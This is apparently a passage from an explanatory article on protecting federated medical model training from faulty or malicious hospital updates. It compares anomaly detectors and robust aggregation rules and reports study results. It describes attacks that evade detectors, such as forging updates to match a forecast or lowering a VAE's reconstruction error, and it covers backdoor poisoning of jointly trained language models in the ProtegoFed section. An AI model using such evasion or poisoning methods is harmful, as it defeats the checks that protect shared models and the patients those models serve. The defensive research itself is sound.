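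Reference data also allow a more direct test, which is whether a hospital's update makes the model better. The difficulty is that the answer depends on which other updates the coordinator has already included. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team, deals with this by averaging over the possible orders. Let $L(S)$ be the model's error on the reference data after the coordinator combines the updates of the hospitals in $S$. For a random order $m$ of the hospitals, let $S_m$ be those that come before hospital $k$. Then

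$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big[L(S_m) - L(S_m \cup \{k\})\big]$$

Here $M$ is the number of orders the coordinator tries. Ten hospitals can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so Karami and colleagues sample between 50 and 200 orders each round. A positive value means the hospital's update usually reduces the error. The Shapley value can detect a harmful update even if its size and direction are normal, but only if the harm appears in the reference data.

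### Comparing a hospital with its own past

The coordinator can also check whether an update fits the hospital's earlier ones. FLDetector predicts each update from previous rounds, using an estimate of how the model's error curves around its current parameters. According to *FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025), FLDetector then measures how far each participant's update is from the predicted one and checks whether these discrepancies form more than one group. If they do, it splits the participants into two groups, labelled honest and malicious.

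FLANDERS, by Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, in *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks via Multidimensional Time Series*, forecasts all the participants at once. Let $W_t$ be a table with one column for each participant, containing the model it returned in round $t$. The forecast is

$$\hat{W}_t = A\,W_{t-1}\,B$$

The matrix $A$ describes how parameters affect one another from round to round, and $B$ describes how participants do. The coordinator estimates both from recent rounds. Each participant's anomaly score is the distance between its column in the forecast and the model it sent, and the coordinator keeps the participants with the lowest scores. To save computation, FLANDERS uses only 500 randomly chosen parameters.

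The team tested FLANDERS on everyday image collections with 100 simulated participants, 20% of them malicious in each round. For three of the four attacks, FLANDERS flagged every malicious participant and no honest ones. In the fourth attack, malicious participants search for the most damaging update they can send. On the two simplest image collections, only 13% of the participants FLANDERS flagged under this attack were malicious, compared with the 20% expected from flagging at random.

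The perfect scores probably depend on knowing the number of attackers, which a real coordinator wouldn't have. In every test, precision (the share of flagged participants that are malicious) equals recall (the share of malicious participants that the detector flags). That happens when a detector flags exactly as many participants as there are attackers. Gabrielli and colleagues say that FLANDERS does not need this number, but the coordinator must still decide how many participants to keep.

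FLDetector did no better than chance in the same tests. The tests put FLDetector at a disadvantage because it averages its scores over several rounds, and the malicious participants changed every round. It might do better against a hospital with a persistent fault.

Forecasting can also reduce accuracy. Gabrielli and colleagues tested an attacker that knew which 500 parameters the coordinator was checking and replaced them with the forecast values. The forged updates then fitted the forecast better than honest ones, so the filter kept them and discarded honest updates. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 65% with FLANDERS and 78% without it. The team considers an attacker with this knowledge unrealistic. An attacker that had to guess the parameters reduced accuracy much less.

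Instead of forecasting, a coordinator can learn what honest updates normally look like. One tool for this is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that compresses an update into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. After training on honest updates, it rebuilds similar ones well and strange ones badly. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error:

$$e_k = \lVert \Delta_k - \mathrm{VAE}(\Delta_k) \rVert^2$$

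GShield, the detector by Sameera and colleagues, learns a simpler baseline. It treats the first 5 to 15 rounds as safe, groups the updates by cosine similarity, and takes the larger, denser group to be honest. From that group it records the average similarity $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$. In later rounds, it flags any participant whose similarity $s_k$ is too far from the average:

$$\frac{|s_k - \mu|}{\sigma} > z$$

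The coordinator sets the threshold $z$. If honest similarities followed a bell curve, a threshold of 2.33 would flag 2% of honest updates.

Sameera and colleagues tested GShield on network-traffic records, with a quarter of the participants relabelling one class as another. With five safe rounds, the model still recognised 77% of the attacked class on one dataset, compared with less than 1% under four other defences. But the attacks in these experiments always began after the safe rounds. If a hospital's scanner is miscalibrated from the first day, the detector can learn to treat that hospital's updates as normal. FLANDERS has a similar weakness, and Gabrielli and colleagues advise coordinators to use a robust aggregation rule in the first round.

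### OptiGradTrust

Each of these signals misses something, so Karami and colleagues combined six of them in OptiGradTrust. The system measures each update's size, its cosine similarity to a reference update, its average similarity to the other hospitals' updates, the share of its parameters whose sign matches the reference, its VAE reconstruction error, and its Shapley value. A neural network learns how much each signal should count. A second program, trained by trial and error, adjusts the result to produce a trust weight for each hospital. The coordinator multiplies the hospital's update by this weight, and the system flags hospitals it classifies as malicious.

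The main detection tests used two collections of brain MRI scans, a public set of 6,983 images and OASIS, which has 436 scanning sessions from 376 people. Both cover four grades of dementia. The team divided each collection among ten simulated hospitals, four of them malicious. The malicious hospitals multiplied their updates by 30, reversed the signs, added heavy noise, or trained on data with 90% of the labels changed. The table gives averages over five runs. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one score, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is 1 for a perfect detector.

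| Attack | OASIS precision | OASIS recall | OASIS F1 | Larger set F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled updates | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Reversed signs | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Flipped labels | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

OptiGradTrust detected scaled updates almost perfectly. Its scores for reversed signs and flipped labels are weaker than they appear, because four of the ten hospitals were malicious. Flagging hospitals at random would give a precision of about 0.40, and flagging all ten would give an F1 of 0.57. Wrong labels are also the most likely of these faults in an ordinary hospital.

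Even the result for scaled updates is uncertain, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. A second OASIS table gives a recall of 47% and an F1 of 63% under the same stated conditions. In repeat runs on the larger set, with three malicious hospitals multiplying their updates by 10 to 100, F1 ranged from 51% to 64%. Another table reports an F1 of 80% with perfect precision and recall, which is impossible because those scores would give an F1 of 100%.

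Karami and colleagues stress that the model stayed accurate even when the detector missed the attackers. In most of their runs, however, the model was about as accurate without any defence. When attackers multiplied their updates by 20, OptiGradTrust and plain averaging both had accuracy between 64.3% and 64.4% in the three-run comparison. OptiGradTrust's accuracy was also the same whether 10% or 60% of the hospitals reversed the signs of their updates. The trust weights probably don't explain this, because in the one run for which the paper reports them, every hospital's average weight fell between 0.322 and 0.340, so the coordinator treated attackers and honest hospitals almost alike.

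The clearest exception is a single longer run in which four hospitals multiplied their updates by 20. Accuracy was 89.1% with the full system and 78.8% with plain averaging. When the team repeated the run without the Shapley value, accuracy fell to 79.0%, so that signal accounted for nearly all the benefit. Removing the VAE changed nothing. Under noise, removing the VAE reduced accuracy from 63.3% to 59.7%, but plain averaging reached 63.4%.

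The Shapley value can miss an attacker too. In one run, a malicious hospital kept the highest value throughout because its patients happened to resemble those in the coordinator's test data. Computing the Shapley value also took 12.1 of the 12.3 seconds that scoring added to each round.

In another test, the attackers behaved honestly for twelve rounds and then began multiplying their updates by 20. After the switch, OptiGradTrust's F1 was 62%. A simpler version that gave all six signals equal weight scored 36%, so learning the weights helped. The system scored 61% without the trial-and-error program, so that program contributed almost nothing.

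The team also gave an attacker a copy of the VAE. Before sending an update, the attacker adjusted it in 20 small steps to lower the reconstruction error while still pushing the model in a harmful direction. F1 fell from 58% to 33%. Accuracy didn't change, but this is weak evidence for the defence because the original attack had not harmed even the undefended model. Karami and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries to evade all six signals at once.

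On unevenly distributed data, OptiGradTrust detected noise much better than FLTrust, with an F1 of 91% against 47%. FLTrust detected reversed signs better, with 41% against 13%, though results varied widely between runs. The software also recorded 91% on noise for plain averaging, which has no detector. Karami and colleagues attribute that figure to how the software logs results, but it makes OptiGradTrust's score harder to interpret.

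The OASIS results provide little evidence about patients. The test set had about 87 scans, and the model graded 68% of them correctly, while always answering "no dementia" would have been right about 52% of the time. None of the differences in accuracy between defences was statistically significant. Karami and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and say it needs testing on scans from many real centres before anyone considers clinical use.

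### Other new signals

Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, measure in five ways the detail an update loses when the coordinator compresses and restores it. This loss may differ between honest and malicious updates that otherwise look alike, so their method gives less weight to participants whose measurements are far from the majority's. With 9 of 25 participants malicious, the method had the best accuracy in 7 of 18 tests and came within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the others. In all the tests, participants had similar data, which hospitals seldom have.

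FLAegis, by Mármol Campos and colleagues, converts each update into a string of letters, each standing for a range of values, so that small differences disappear and large ones stand out. It then groups similar strings. Unlike ASMR, it can place all participants in one group and exclude nobody. If there is more than one group, it splits the participants into two and flags the smaller. In a federation with one children's hospital and nine general ones, this could flag the children's hospital just because its patients are different.

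### When every hospital holds some of the poison

A detector that compares hospitals needs at least one of them to look different, so it fails if an outsider has planted poisoned records at all of them. In Abtahi's scenario, people posing as patients and reciting scripted histories could do this if they visited enough hospitals. Each hospital would train honestly on its own records, and the updates would all be skewed in the same direction.

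*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in language models that several organisations train together on questions and answers. When about 2% of every participant's records were poisoned, the shared model began to show the backdoor, and at around 10% the effect was strong. Excluding participants would not help, because all of them were affected and most of their data was good.

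ProtegoFed therefore moves the check to the participants, who can read their own records. Before training, each participant computes how every record would change the model, converts these changes into frequencies, and groups similar records. Backdoor records tend to form their own group because they all train the model to give the same response. But a participant with few records may not see this pattern. When ten participants each ran an earlier method of this kind alone, it found between 47% and 79% of the poisoned records. In ProtegoFed, participants send the coordinator only the centre of their main group. The coordinator compares these centres and helps each participant decide which records to remove.

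Zhao and colleagues report that the check identified 92% to 100% of the poisoned records and reduced the attack success rate almost to zero. It relies on every participant running it honestly, so a coordinator would still need to score updates in case a participant was malicious.

### How many alarms are real

Most experiments make 20% to 40% of the participants malicious. In a working federation, bad updates are probably much rarer, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose ten hospitals train for 100 rounds and send 1,000 updates, of which 5 are bad. The detector catches 80% of bad updates and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones:

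$$\text{real alarms} = 5 \times 0.80 = 4, \qquad \text{false alarms} = 995 \times 0.02 \approx 20$$

Only 4 of about 24 alarms, or one in six, are real. If 400 of the 1,000 updates were bad, as in the OptiGradTrust tests, the same detector would raise 320 real alarms and 12 false ones, so 96% of its alarms would be real. Precision in such an experiment is therefore a poor guide to precision in practice. The false-alarm rate is more useful, because the coordinator can combine it with an estimate of how common bad updates are.

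ASMR would do worse in this federation because it cuts at the largest gap, which excludes at least one update every round. At least 95 of the 100 rounds contain no bad update, so the coordinator would wrongly exclude at least 95 updates to catch at most 5.

A stricter threshold helps if it doesn't miss many more bad updates. At a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, there would be 2 false alarms, and two in three alarms would be real. The coordinator could also wait until a hospital triggers an alarm in two consecutive rounds. An honest hospital would do this less than once in 100 rounds if false alarms were random, but they often aren't, because a hospital with unusual patients can trigger one every round. Waiting would also miss any bad update that a hospital sends only once.

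Since one in six alarms is a bad update, automatically excluding every flagged hospital would mostly remove honest work. Asking the hospital about each alarm is more practical, since 24 alarms over 100 rounds is about one every four rounds, and a hospital can check whether it has changed its software, scanner or labels. The detector still misses one of the five bad updates, and without another safeguard the coordinator averages it in at full weight.

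## Combining updates so that no hospital can dominate

The coordinator can protect the shared model from a bad update without identifying which update is bad. It does this by replacing the average with a robust aggregation rule, which limits how far a few updates can move the result, whatever numbers they contain. Computer scientists designed most of these rules for dozens of machines with similar data. A clinical federation may have only four hospitals, one with nearly half the patients, and some of the rules fail under those conditions.

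### How the rules work

Suppose five hospitals send updates of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 and −10 for one parameter, and the −10 comes from a faulty script. The other four updates average 1.075. The plain average of all five is −1.14, so one hospital has reversed the direction of the step. In the formulas below, $n$ is the number of hospitals (in FedAvg, it is the number of patients) and $f$ is the number of bad hospitals the coordinator wants to withstand, here 1.

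The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter $j$ separately:

$$\text{median}_j = \mathrm{med}(\Delta_{1,j}, \dots, \Delta_{n,j})$$

The median here is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the faulty hospital sent −10,000. With an even number of hospitals, the median is the average of the two middle values.

The trimmed mean drops the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. If $\Delta_{(i),j}$ is the $i$-th smallest value, then

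$$\text{trimmed mean}_j = \frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{i=f+1}^{n-f} \Delta_{(i),j}$$

Dropping −10 and 1.4 leaves an average of 0.97. The 1.4 came from an honest hospital, but the rule always trims both ends. The median and the trimmed mean both work only if bad hospitals are a minority, $n \ge 2f+1$. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proved that both can come close to the smallest error any rule can achieve if all participants draw their data from the same population.

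Krum doesn't average at all. It picks one hospital's entire update, the one with the closest neighbours. Each hospital's score is the sum of squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, a set written $N_k$:

$$s_k = \sum_{j \in N_k} \lVert \Delta_k - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

In the example, each hospital has two such neighbours. The scores are 0.13, 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 and 237.64, so Krum picks the second update, 1.0.

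Blanchard and colleagues, who devised Krum, explain why it ignores distant updates. Suppose the coordinator instead chose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. The −10 pulls the average of the five updates down to −1.14, and an accomplice at a sixth hospital could then send exactly that value. No point has a smaller total squared distance to the updates than their average, so the coordinator would choose −1.14 over every honest update.

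Krum needs $n \ge 2f+3$ because up to $f$ of a hospital's $n-f-2$ neighbours may be bad, and at least one must be honest. If one of four hospitals were bad, the coordinator would compare each hospital with a single neighbour, which could be the bad one. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) relaxes the condition by counting one more neighbour. This version works whenever fewer than half the hospitals are bad, so it would allow one bad hospital out of four.

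Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, usually $m = n-f$:

$$\text{Multi-Krum} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k \in S_m} \Delta_k$$

Here $S_m$ is the set of hospitals with those scores. In the example it leaves out −10 and gives 1.075, exactly the honest average. Multi-Krum has long been more popular than Krum, but Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, were the first to prove it robust, using the relaxed neighbour count. They compare the rule's squared error with how much the honest updates differ among themselves:

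$$\kappa^* = \text{worst case of } \frac{\lVert \text{result} - \text{honest average} \rVert^2}{\text{average squared distance of honest updates from their average}}$$

For six hospitals, one of them bad, the bounds put this ratio between 0.67 and 7.3 for Krum and between 1 and 3.7 for Multi-Krum. Multi-Krum therefore has the better guarantee, but because the ranges overlap, its actual worst case may not be better than Krum's.

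Bulyan combines two of these ideas. As *FedGraM* (2025) describes it, the coordinator first applies Krum repeatedly to select $n-2f$ updates. For each parameter it then averages the $n-4f$ selected values closest to their median, a set written $M_j$:

$$\text{Bulyan}_j = \frac{1}{n-4f}\sum_{k \in M_j} \Delta_{k,j}$$

It needs $n \ge 4f+3$, which means seven hospitals to withstand one bad one and eleven to withstand two. Five hospitals cannot use it.

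The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, with an optional weight $\alpha_k$ for each hospital:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \sum_{k=1}^{n} \alpha_k \lVert z - \Delta_k \rVert$$

For a single parameter and equal weights, the geometric median is the ordinary median, 1.0. For a whole update, it differs from the parameter-by-parameter median because it treats the update as one point. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, built a federated method on the geometric median that also works on encrypted updates, since the coordinator can compute it from sums alone. Its protection depends on $\theta$, the share of the total weight that bad hospitals hold. The result's distance from any reference point is at most $2(1-\theta)/(1-2\theta)$ times that of the furthest honest update. If one of four equally weighted hospitals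 is bad, the factor is 3. If the bad hospital holds 40.9% of the weight, the factor is 6.5, and at one half there is no guarantee.

Centred clipping, from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, keeps every hospital but limits its pull. The coordinator starts from a reference $v$, normally the previous round's combined update, and shortens any update that is further than $\tau$ from it:

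$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} (\Delta_k - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_k - v \rVert}\right)$$

With the reference $v = 1.0$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the four honest updates keep their full effect. The update of −10 is 11 below the reference but counts as only 0.5 below it, and the result is 0.96. The proof that this works assumes that at most 10% of participants are bad. In a federation of four or six hospitals, a single bad one exceeds that limit.

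| Rule | Result in the example | Hospitals needed for $f$ bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −1.14 | No protection |
| Median | 1.00 | $2f+1$ |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | $2f+1$ |
| Krum | 1.00 | $2f+3$ |
| Multi-Krum | 1.08 | $2f+3$ |
| Bulyan | Cannot run | $4f+3$ |
| Geometric median, equal weights | 1.00 | $2f+1$ |
| Centred clipping | 0.96 | $10f$, for the proof |

An update of −10 is an easy test. If the bad hospital sends 0.7 instead, Multi-Krum gives the honest 1.4 the worst score, drops it, and returns 0.90. The attacker moves the result further by sending 0.7 than by sending −10.

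*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) adds a step before any of these rules. It replaces each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest updates, including itself. In the original example, each of the four honest updates becomes 1.075 and −10 becomes about −1.78, so even the median returns the exact honest average. If the attacker sends 0.7 instead of −10, mixing followed by the median gives 0.90, the same as Multi-Krum.

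### Testing the rules on real hospital splits

Simulated hospitals can lack differences that real ones have. Tissue slides, for example, vary with how each hospital stains, stores and scans them. *FLamby* (Ogier du Terrail, Ayed and colleagues, 2022) therefore brings together seven public medical datasets and divides each by the source of its cases. Each dataset has two to six participants, which are usually hospitals or groups of hospitals but are scanner manufacturers in the lung CT dataset.

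Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, used three of these datasets to test plain averaging and the seven robust rules.

| Task | Participants and their shares of the training data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Detect heart disease from patient records | Cleveland 40.9%, Hungary 35.4%, VA 17.5%, Switzerland 6.2% | Accuracy |
| Rank breast cancer patients by risk of death | US Northeast 28.6%, West 18.9%, South 18.0%, Midwest 14.9%, Europe 14.9%, Canada 4.6% | C-index |
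| Classify skin lesions from photographs | Centres 0 to 5: 53.4%, 17.0%, 14.5%, 9.7%, 3.5%, 1.9% | Balanced accuracy |

The C-index is the share of comparable patient pairs that the model ranks correctly. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for each type of lesion, so rare types count as much as common ones.

The study consists of 54,214 training runs. Malkani tried each participant as the attacker, then each pair, usually with 20 random starts. The attackers flipped labels, reversed the signs of their updates, sent noise, sent the honest hospitals' average update reversed and halved, or hid a small change within the honest hospitals' normal variation. Malkani tested most rules both with equal weights and with weights based on patient numbers. He had first reproduced FLamby's published results for FedAvg and fixed the training settings without looking at the test data.

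A further 30,130 combinations never ran because there were too few hospitals for the rule. With one bad hospital out of four, Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan are invalid. The trimmed mean is valid but redundant, because it averages the middle two of the four values, which gives the median. The two rules produced identical results in all 500 runs that Malkani compared. That leaves the median, the geometric median and centred clipping. With two bad hospitals out of four, no rule works, because the honest hospitals are no longer a majority.

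If one of six hospitals is bad, the group can use every method except Bulyan. If two are bad, it can't use Krum or Multi-Krum either, and the trimmed mean again becomes the median. Malkani applied Krum's original condition. Krum might still be usable in some of these cases under the relaxed condition, but the study didn't test this.

Another common remedy is to average the hospitals' updates in random groups before applying a rule, but this also needs more participants. Malkani points out that it is impossible with four hospitals and that six hospitals would form only three groups.

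### When patient numbers decide the result

Weighting by patient numbers improved accuracy when every hospital was honest. Compared with equal weights, it raised the score of a simple average by 3.4 points on heart disease, 0.6 on breast cancer and 5.2 on skin lesions. But using the same weights in a robust rule can let one hospital control the result.

To find a weighted median, the coordinator sorts the hospitals' values for a parameter and adds up their patient shares in that order until the total passes one half. If one hospital has 53.4% of the patients, the total passes one half at that hospital, wherever its value falls in the order. The weighted median is therefore that hospital's value for every parameter in every round.

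On the skin images, centre 0 supplied essentially the whole combined update under the weighted median and the weighted geometric median, even when nobody was attacking. Accuracy on centre 1's patients was 43.1% with the weighted median, compared with 74.3% under FedAvg. Centres 1 to 5 would have lost at most 0.7 points by leaving the federation, so they gained almost nothing from taking part. Under other rules, a centre would have lost up to 42 points on its own patients by leaving.

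When centre 0 attacked, the weighted median was simply centre 0's bad update, and balanced accuracy fell to about 12%, the level expected from guessing among the eight lesion types. When any two of the other centres attacked, the model lost no accuracy, because their updates already had no effect on the weighted median. Weighted centred clipping also failed when centre 0 attacked. It limits how far each hospital's update can move the model, but with the weights included, centre 0 could still move it further than the other five combined.

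The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum avoided this problem. Malkani's versions count hospitals equally to determine what to discard, then weight what remains by patient numbers. When centre 0 attacked, the attack itself lowered performance by 3.0 points with the trimmed mean and 1.7 with Multi-Krum, compared with 25.1 with the weighted median.

A hospital can also gain control during training if another drops out. No hospital has a majority of the data in the heart disease federation, but if Cleveland dropped out, Hungary would hold 59.9% of the remaining data, and if Hungary dropped out, Cleveland would hold 63.4%. A coordinator that uses a weighted median would have to recheck the shares each time a hospital missed a round.

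Malkani assumed that hospitals report their patient numbers truthfully. The Swiss hospital trained on 30 patients and the other three hospitals on 456 between them, so the Swiss hospital could control the weighted median by claiming 457. In *FedSECA*, Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues (2024) consider self-reported numbers too unreliable when some participants may be malicious, so they give every participant equal weight.

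Weighting also made attacks worse where no hospital had close to a majority of the data. The Northeast had 28.6% of the breast cancer data, but when it attacked, weighting increased the damage from 6.9 to 14.5 points under the geometric median and from 8.7 to 14.1 points under centred clipping.

### Separating lost data from attack damage

When a large hospital turns malicious, the shared model suffers the attack and also loses the honest data that the hospital would have contributed. No aggregation rule can bring those data back. To separate the two effects, Malkani repeated each run with the attacker left out. The absent hospital still drew its random batches of patients without training on them, so the others generally processed exactly the same patients in the same order as before. The change in the score then splits into two parts:

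$$\underbrace{\text{attacked} - \text{clean}}_{\text{total change}} = \underbrace{\text{left out} - \text{clean}}_{\text{lost data}} + \underbrace{\text{attacked} - \text{left out}}_{\text{attack damage}}$$

The table gives both parts, in points, when the largest participant attacks. It leaves out the attack that hides within normal variation. Attackers build the update for that attack from all the hospitals' honest updates, including their own, so it would restore some of the missing data's influence and make the attack look less harmful than it is.

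| Rule | Heart: lost data | Heart: attack | Breast: lost data | Breast: attack | Skin: lost data | Skin: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −8.2 | −7.2 | −3.8 | −18.8 | −10.6 | −8.5 |
| FedAvg (weighted) | −1.9 | −15.7 | −3.5 | −25.8 | −15.9 | −17.6 |
| Median | −19.1 | +0.3 | −4.4 | −3.6 | −7.5 | −3.8 |
| Median, weighted | −4.5 | −4.3 | −4.7 | −7.9 | −11.4 | −25.1 |
| Trimmed mean | −19.1 | +0.3 | −2.6 | −4.7 | −9.1 | −2.3 |
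| Trimmed mean, weighted | −20.6 | +6.0 | −1.8 | −6.9 | −12.1 | −3.0 |
| Multi-Krum | invalid | invalid | −3.6 | −5.2 | −13.5 | +2.0 |
| Multi-Krum, weighted | invalid | invalid | −3.5 | −7.7 | −17.5 | −1.7 |
| Geometric median | −15.0 | −1.4 | −6.2 | −6.9 | −7.7 | −3.3 |
| Geometric median, weighted | −5.3 | −9.0 | −2.5 | −14.5 | −14.6 | −19.5 |
| Centred clipping | −19.0 | −1.2 | −3.7 | −8.7 | −10.4 | −2.9 |
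| Centred clipping, weighted | −3.1 | −11.1 | −3.5 | −14.1 | −15.6 | −16.1 |

With equal weights, the robust rules stopped most of the attack on the skin images. The median lost 11.3 points, of which only 3.8 came from the attack. Without the control, a coordinator might have concluded that the rule had failed. Multi-Krum did slightly better with a malicious centre 0 than without centre 0. According to Malkani, rejecting centre 0 made room for centre 3, which Multi-Krum otherwise excludes.

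The heart disease results are less reassuring than they look, because the loss attributed to "lost data" there also includes damage done by the aggregation rule. Removing Cleveland's patients lowered the score by 8.2 points with the plain average and 19.1 points with the median, although the same patients were missing in both cases. This is probably because only three hospitals remain, so the median takes each parameter from a single hospital. When Cleveland is present and sends extreme values, the median of four is the average of two honest values. The control, which leaves Cleveland out, is therefore harder for the median than the attack. This would also explain how the weighted trimmed mean could score 6 points higher with a malicious Cleveland than without Cleveland.

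Averaged over the different attackers and attacks, scores on heart disease were 64.1% to 65.0% for equally weighted robust rules and 64.3% for a plain average, so these rules made almost no difference. The weighted median, geometric median and centred clipping scored roughly 69% to 70%, compared with 67% for FedAvg. Robust rules were more useful with six participants. On breast cancer, a plain average lost 8.8 points, while the robust rules lost 1.5 to 2.9. On skin lesions, a plain average lost 9.4 points, while the robust rules lost 2.2 to 5.5.

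### What the rules cost when everyone is honest

A coordinator could make the model perfectly robust by ignoring every update, as Yin and colleagues point out, but the model would learn nothing. Every robust rule gives up some honest information in every round, even when there is no attack. The next table shows the scores with no attacker and equal weights, when the coordinator guards against one bad hospital.

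| Rule | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| Median | 72.8 | 79.2 | 44.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8 | 80.5 | 46.5 |
| Krum | invalid | 69.0 | 23.2 |
| Multi-Krum | invalid | 81.2 | 48.0 |
| Geometric median | 70.1 | 79.7 | 44.2 |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 | 81.9 | 49.4 |

Krum reduces model performance by far the most. It uses one hospital's update per round and discards the rest. On the breast cancer data, it selected the update from Canada, which had 40 training patients, about 73% of the time. Centred clipping barely reduced performance.

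Robust rules affect hospitals unevenly. Malkani measured each hospital's relative influence, its actual effect on the combined update divided by its nominal share. In the heart disease federation, the median gave Switzerland, the smallest hospital, 0.49 of its share. On the skin images, however, the median gave the largest centre 0.48 of its share and the smallest more than 1.5 times its share, so robust rules don't always penalise small hospitals. Under the geometric median, accuracy on the smallest centre's patients rose from 76.6% to 91.3%, while the overall score fell by more than 5 points.

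The hospitals that lost influence were generally those whose updates were furthest from the rest, whatever their size. The correlation between distance and influence ranged from −0.49 to −1.00 for the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centred clipping. For heart disease, each correlation is based on only four hospitals. In the five-hospital example, the trimmed mean would drop the honest hospital's update of 1.4 in every round if that hospital's patients always pushed the parameter higher.

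Weighting updates by patient count can make this worse for a small hospital. The weighted median gave Switzerland no influence. It also lowered accuracy at the worst-served heart disease hospital from 63.0% under FedAvg to 58.8%.

Karimireddy and colleagues had already produced an extreme version of this effect by training a model on images of handwritten digits. One digit made up half the images, a second made up a quarter, and so on. None of the 16 participants was malicious, and each computed its update from a single image at a time. Most updates in any round therefore came from the two most common digits, and the median and the geometric median treated the others as outliers. Accuracy stopped at 75%, the share of those two digits, because the model never learned the other eight. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this limit.

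### A mild attack on the worst-served hospital

Large attacks are not always the most harmful to individual hospitals. One of Malkani's attackers shifted every parameter by one standard deviation from the honest average, so that the bad update stayed within the hospitals' normal variation. (The usual formula for this attack sets the shift to zero with four or six hospitals and one attacker, which is no attack at all, so Malkani fixed it at one.)

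On heart disease, this attack was the mildest on average. Accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital changed by only 0.3 points under a plain average, but fell by 8.6 points under the geometric median and 9.5 under the median. A coordinator that looked only at average accuracy could have missed these drops.

The median is vulnerable because it depends on which side of the middle an update falls, not how far away it is. In the five-hospital example, the median of the honest updates is 1.05. A bad update of −10 lowers it to 1.0, and so does a bad update of 0.7. The plain average barely moves when the attacker sends 0.7. An attacker can therefore stay close to the other hospitals and still shift the median as much as an extreme update would, in whichever direction it chooses for each parameter.

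The breast cancer results are similar but harder to interpret. The same attack raised the overall C-index under every rule, usually by 1 to 3 points, while the worst-served region's score fell by 2.9 to 8.8 points.

Small pushes can also accumulate. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that a rule which treats each round separately, and ignores which participant sent which update, cannot fully overcome attackers that coordinate over time. Their remedy is for each participant to send a running average of its recent steps:

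$$m_{k,t} = (1-\beta)\,g_{k,t} + \beta\, m_{k,t-1}$$

Here $g_{k,t}$ is the participant's latest step and $\beta$ sets how much of the past to keep. Random variation between honest participants partly cancels out in the average, but a steady push in one direction doesn't, so it becomes easier to see. The method works only if the same participants stay malicious throughout, which is realistic in a federation of a few named hospitals.

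### Choosing a rule for a small federation

Malkani advises coordinators to check the minimum number of hospitals first and to keep patient numbers out of the step that filters updates. A coordinator that wants weights can apply them after the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum selection step. In stress tests, it should run the leave-out control before blaming a rule for a drop in accuracy, and it should look at each hospital's results separately. Malkani recommends centred clipping with equal weights as the best overall compromise.

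The case for centred clipping is strongest when every hospital is honest, and its results under attack are mixed. Malkani cites damage of at most 2.9 points when the largest hospital attacked in the heart disease and skin lesion federations, but on breast cancer the damage was 8.7 points, compared with 3.6 for the median. Equal weights can also lower performance. On the skin images, centred clipping with equal weights scored 49.4 with no attacker, while weighted Multi-Krum scored 52.7 and lost only 1.7 points to an attack by centre 0. But Multi-Krum excluded centre 3 completely when every hospital was honest, and it isn't valid in a federation of four.

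The study has one author and covers only federations of four and six members. All the models are linear. For the skin images, a fixed network turned each photograph into a list of features, and the federation trained only a linear classifier on those features. The breast cancer test data contain just 32 deaths, including two in Europe and one in Canada, so the regional results for breast cancer are very uncertain.

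Benjamin and colleagues used the same six skin centres but trained a full image network. The same two centres always attacked, neither of them the largest, and they had full knowledge of the honest updates and the coordinator's rule. The paper's method, FedSECA, uses a vote to decide whether each parameter should go up or down, giving more weight to hospitals whose updates usually agree with the majority. The coordinator then limits the size of the values and averages only those that match the winning direction. The table shows F1 scores for classifying the lesions.

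| Rule | No attack | Average of seven attacks | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Krum | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Geometric median | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Centred clipping | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| FedSECA | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

As Malkani also found, centred clipping did not hurt performance when every participant was honest, and Krum performed very poorly. But two of the six participants here were attackers, which is more than Krum is designed to tolerate.

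The results under attack are much worse than Malkani's. Centred clipping collapsed completely under one attack and almost completely under another. The stronger attacks and the larger network are more likely explanations than the number of attackers, because centred clipping lost only about 6 points in Malkani's runs with two attackers on the same data. Benjamin and colleagues point out that clipping limits the size of an update but not its direction.

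FedSECA withstood every attack, but it scored a third lower than a plain average when there was no attack. Hospitals that trust one another would have to accept that lower score in every round for protection they might never need.

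## Why an honest but unusual hospital can look like an attacker

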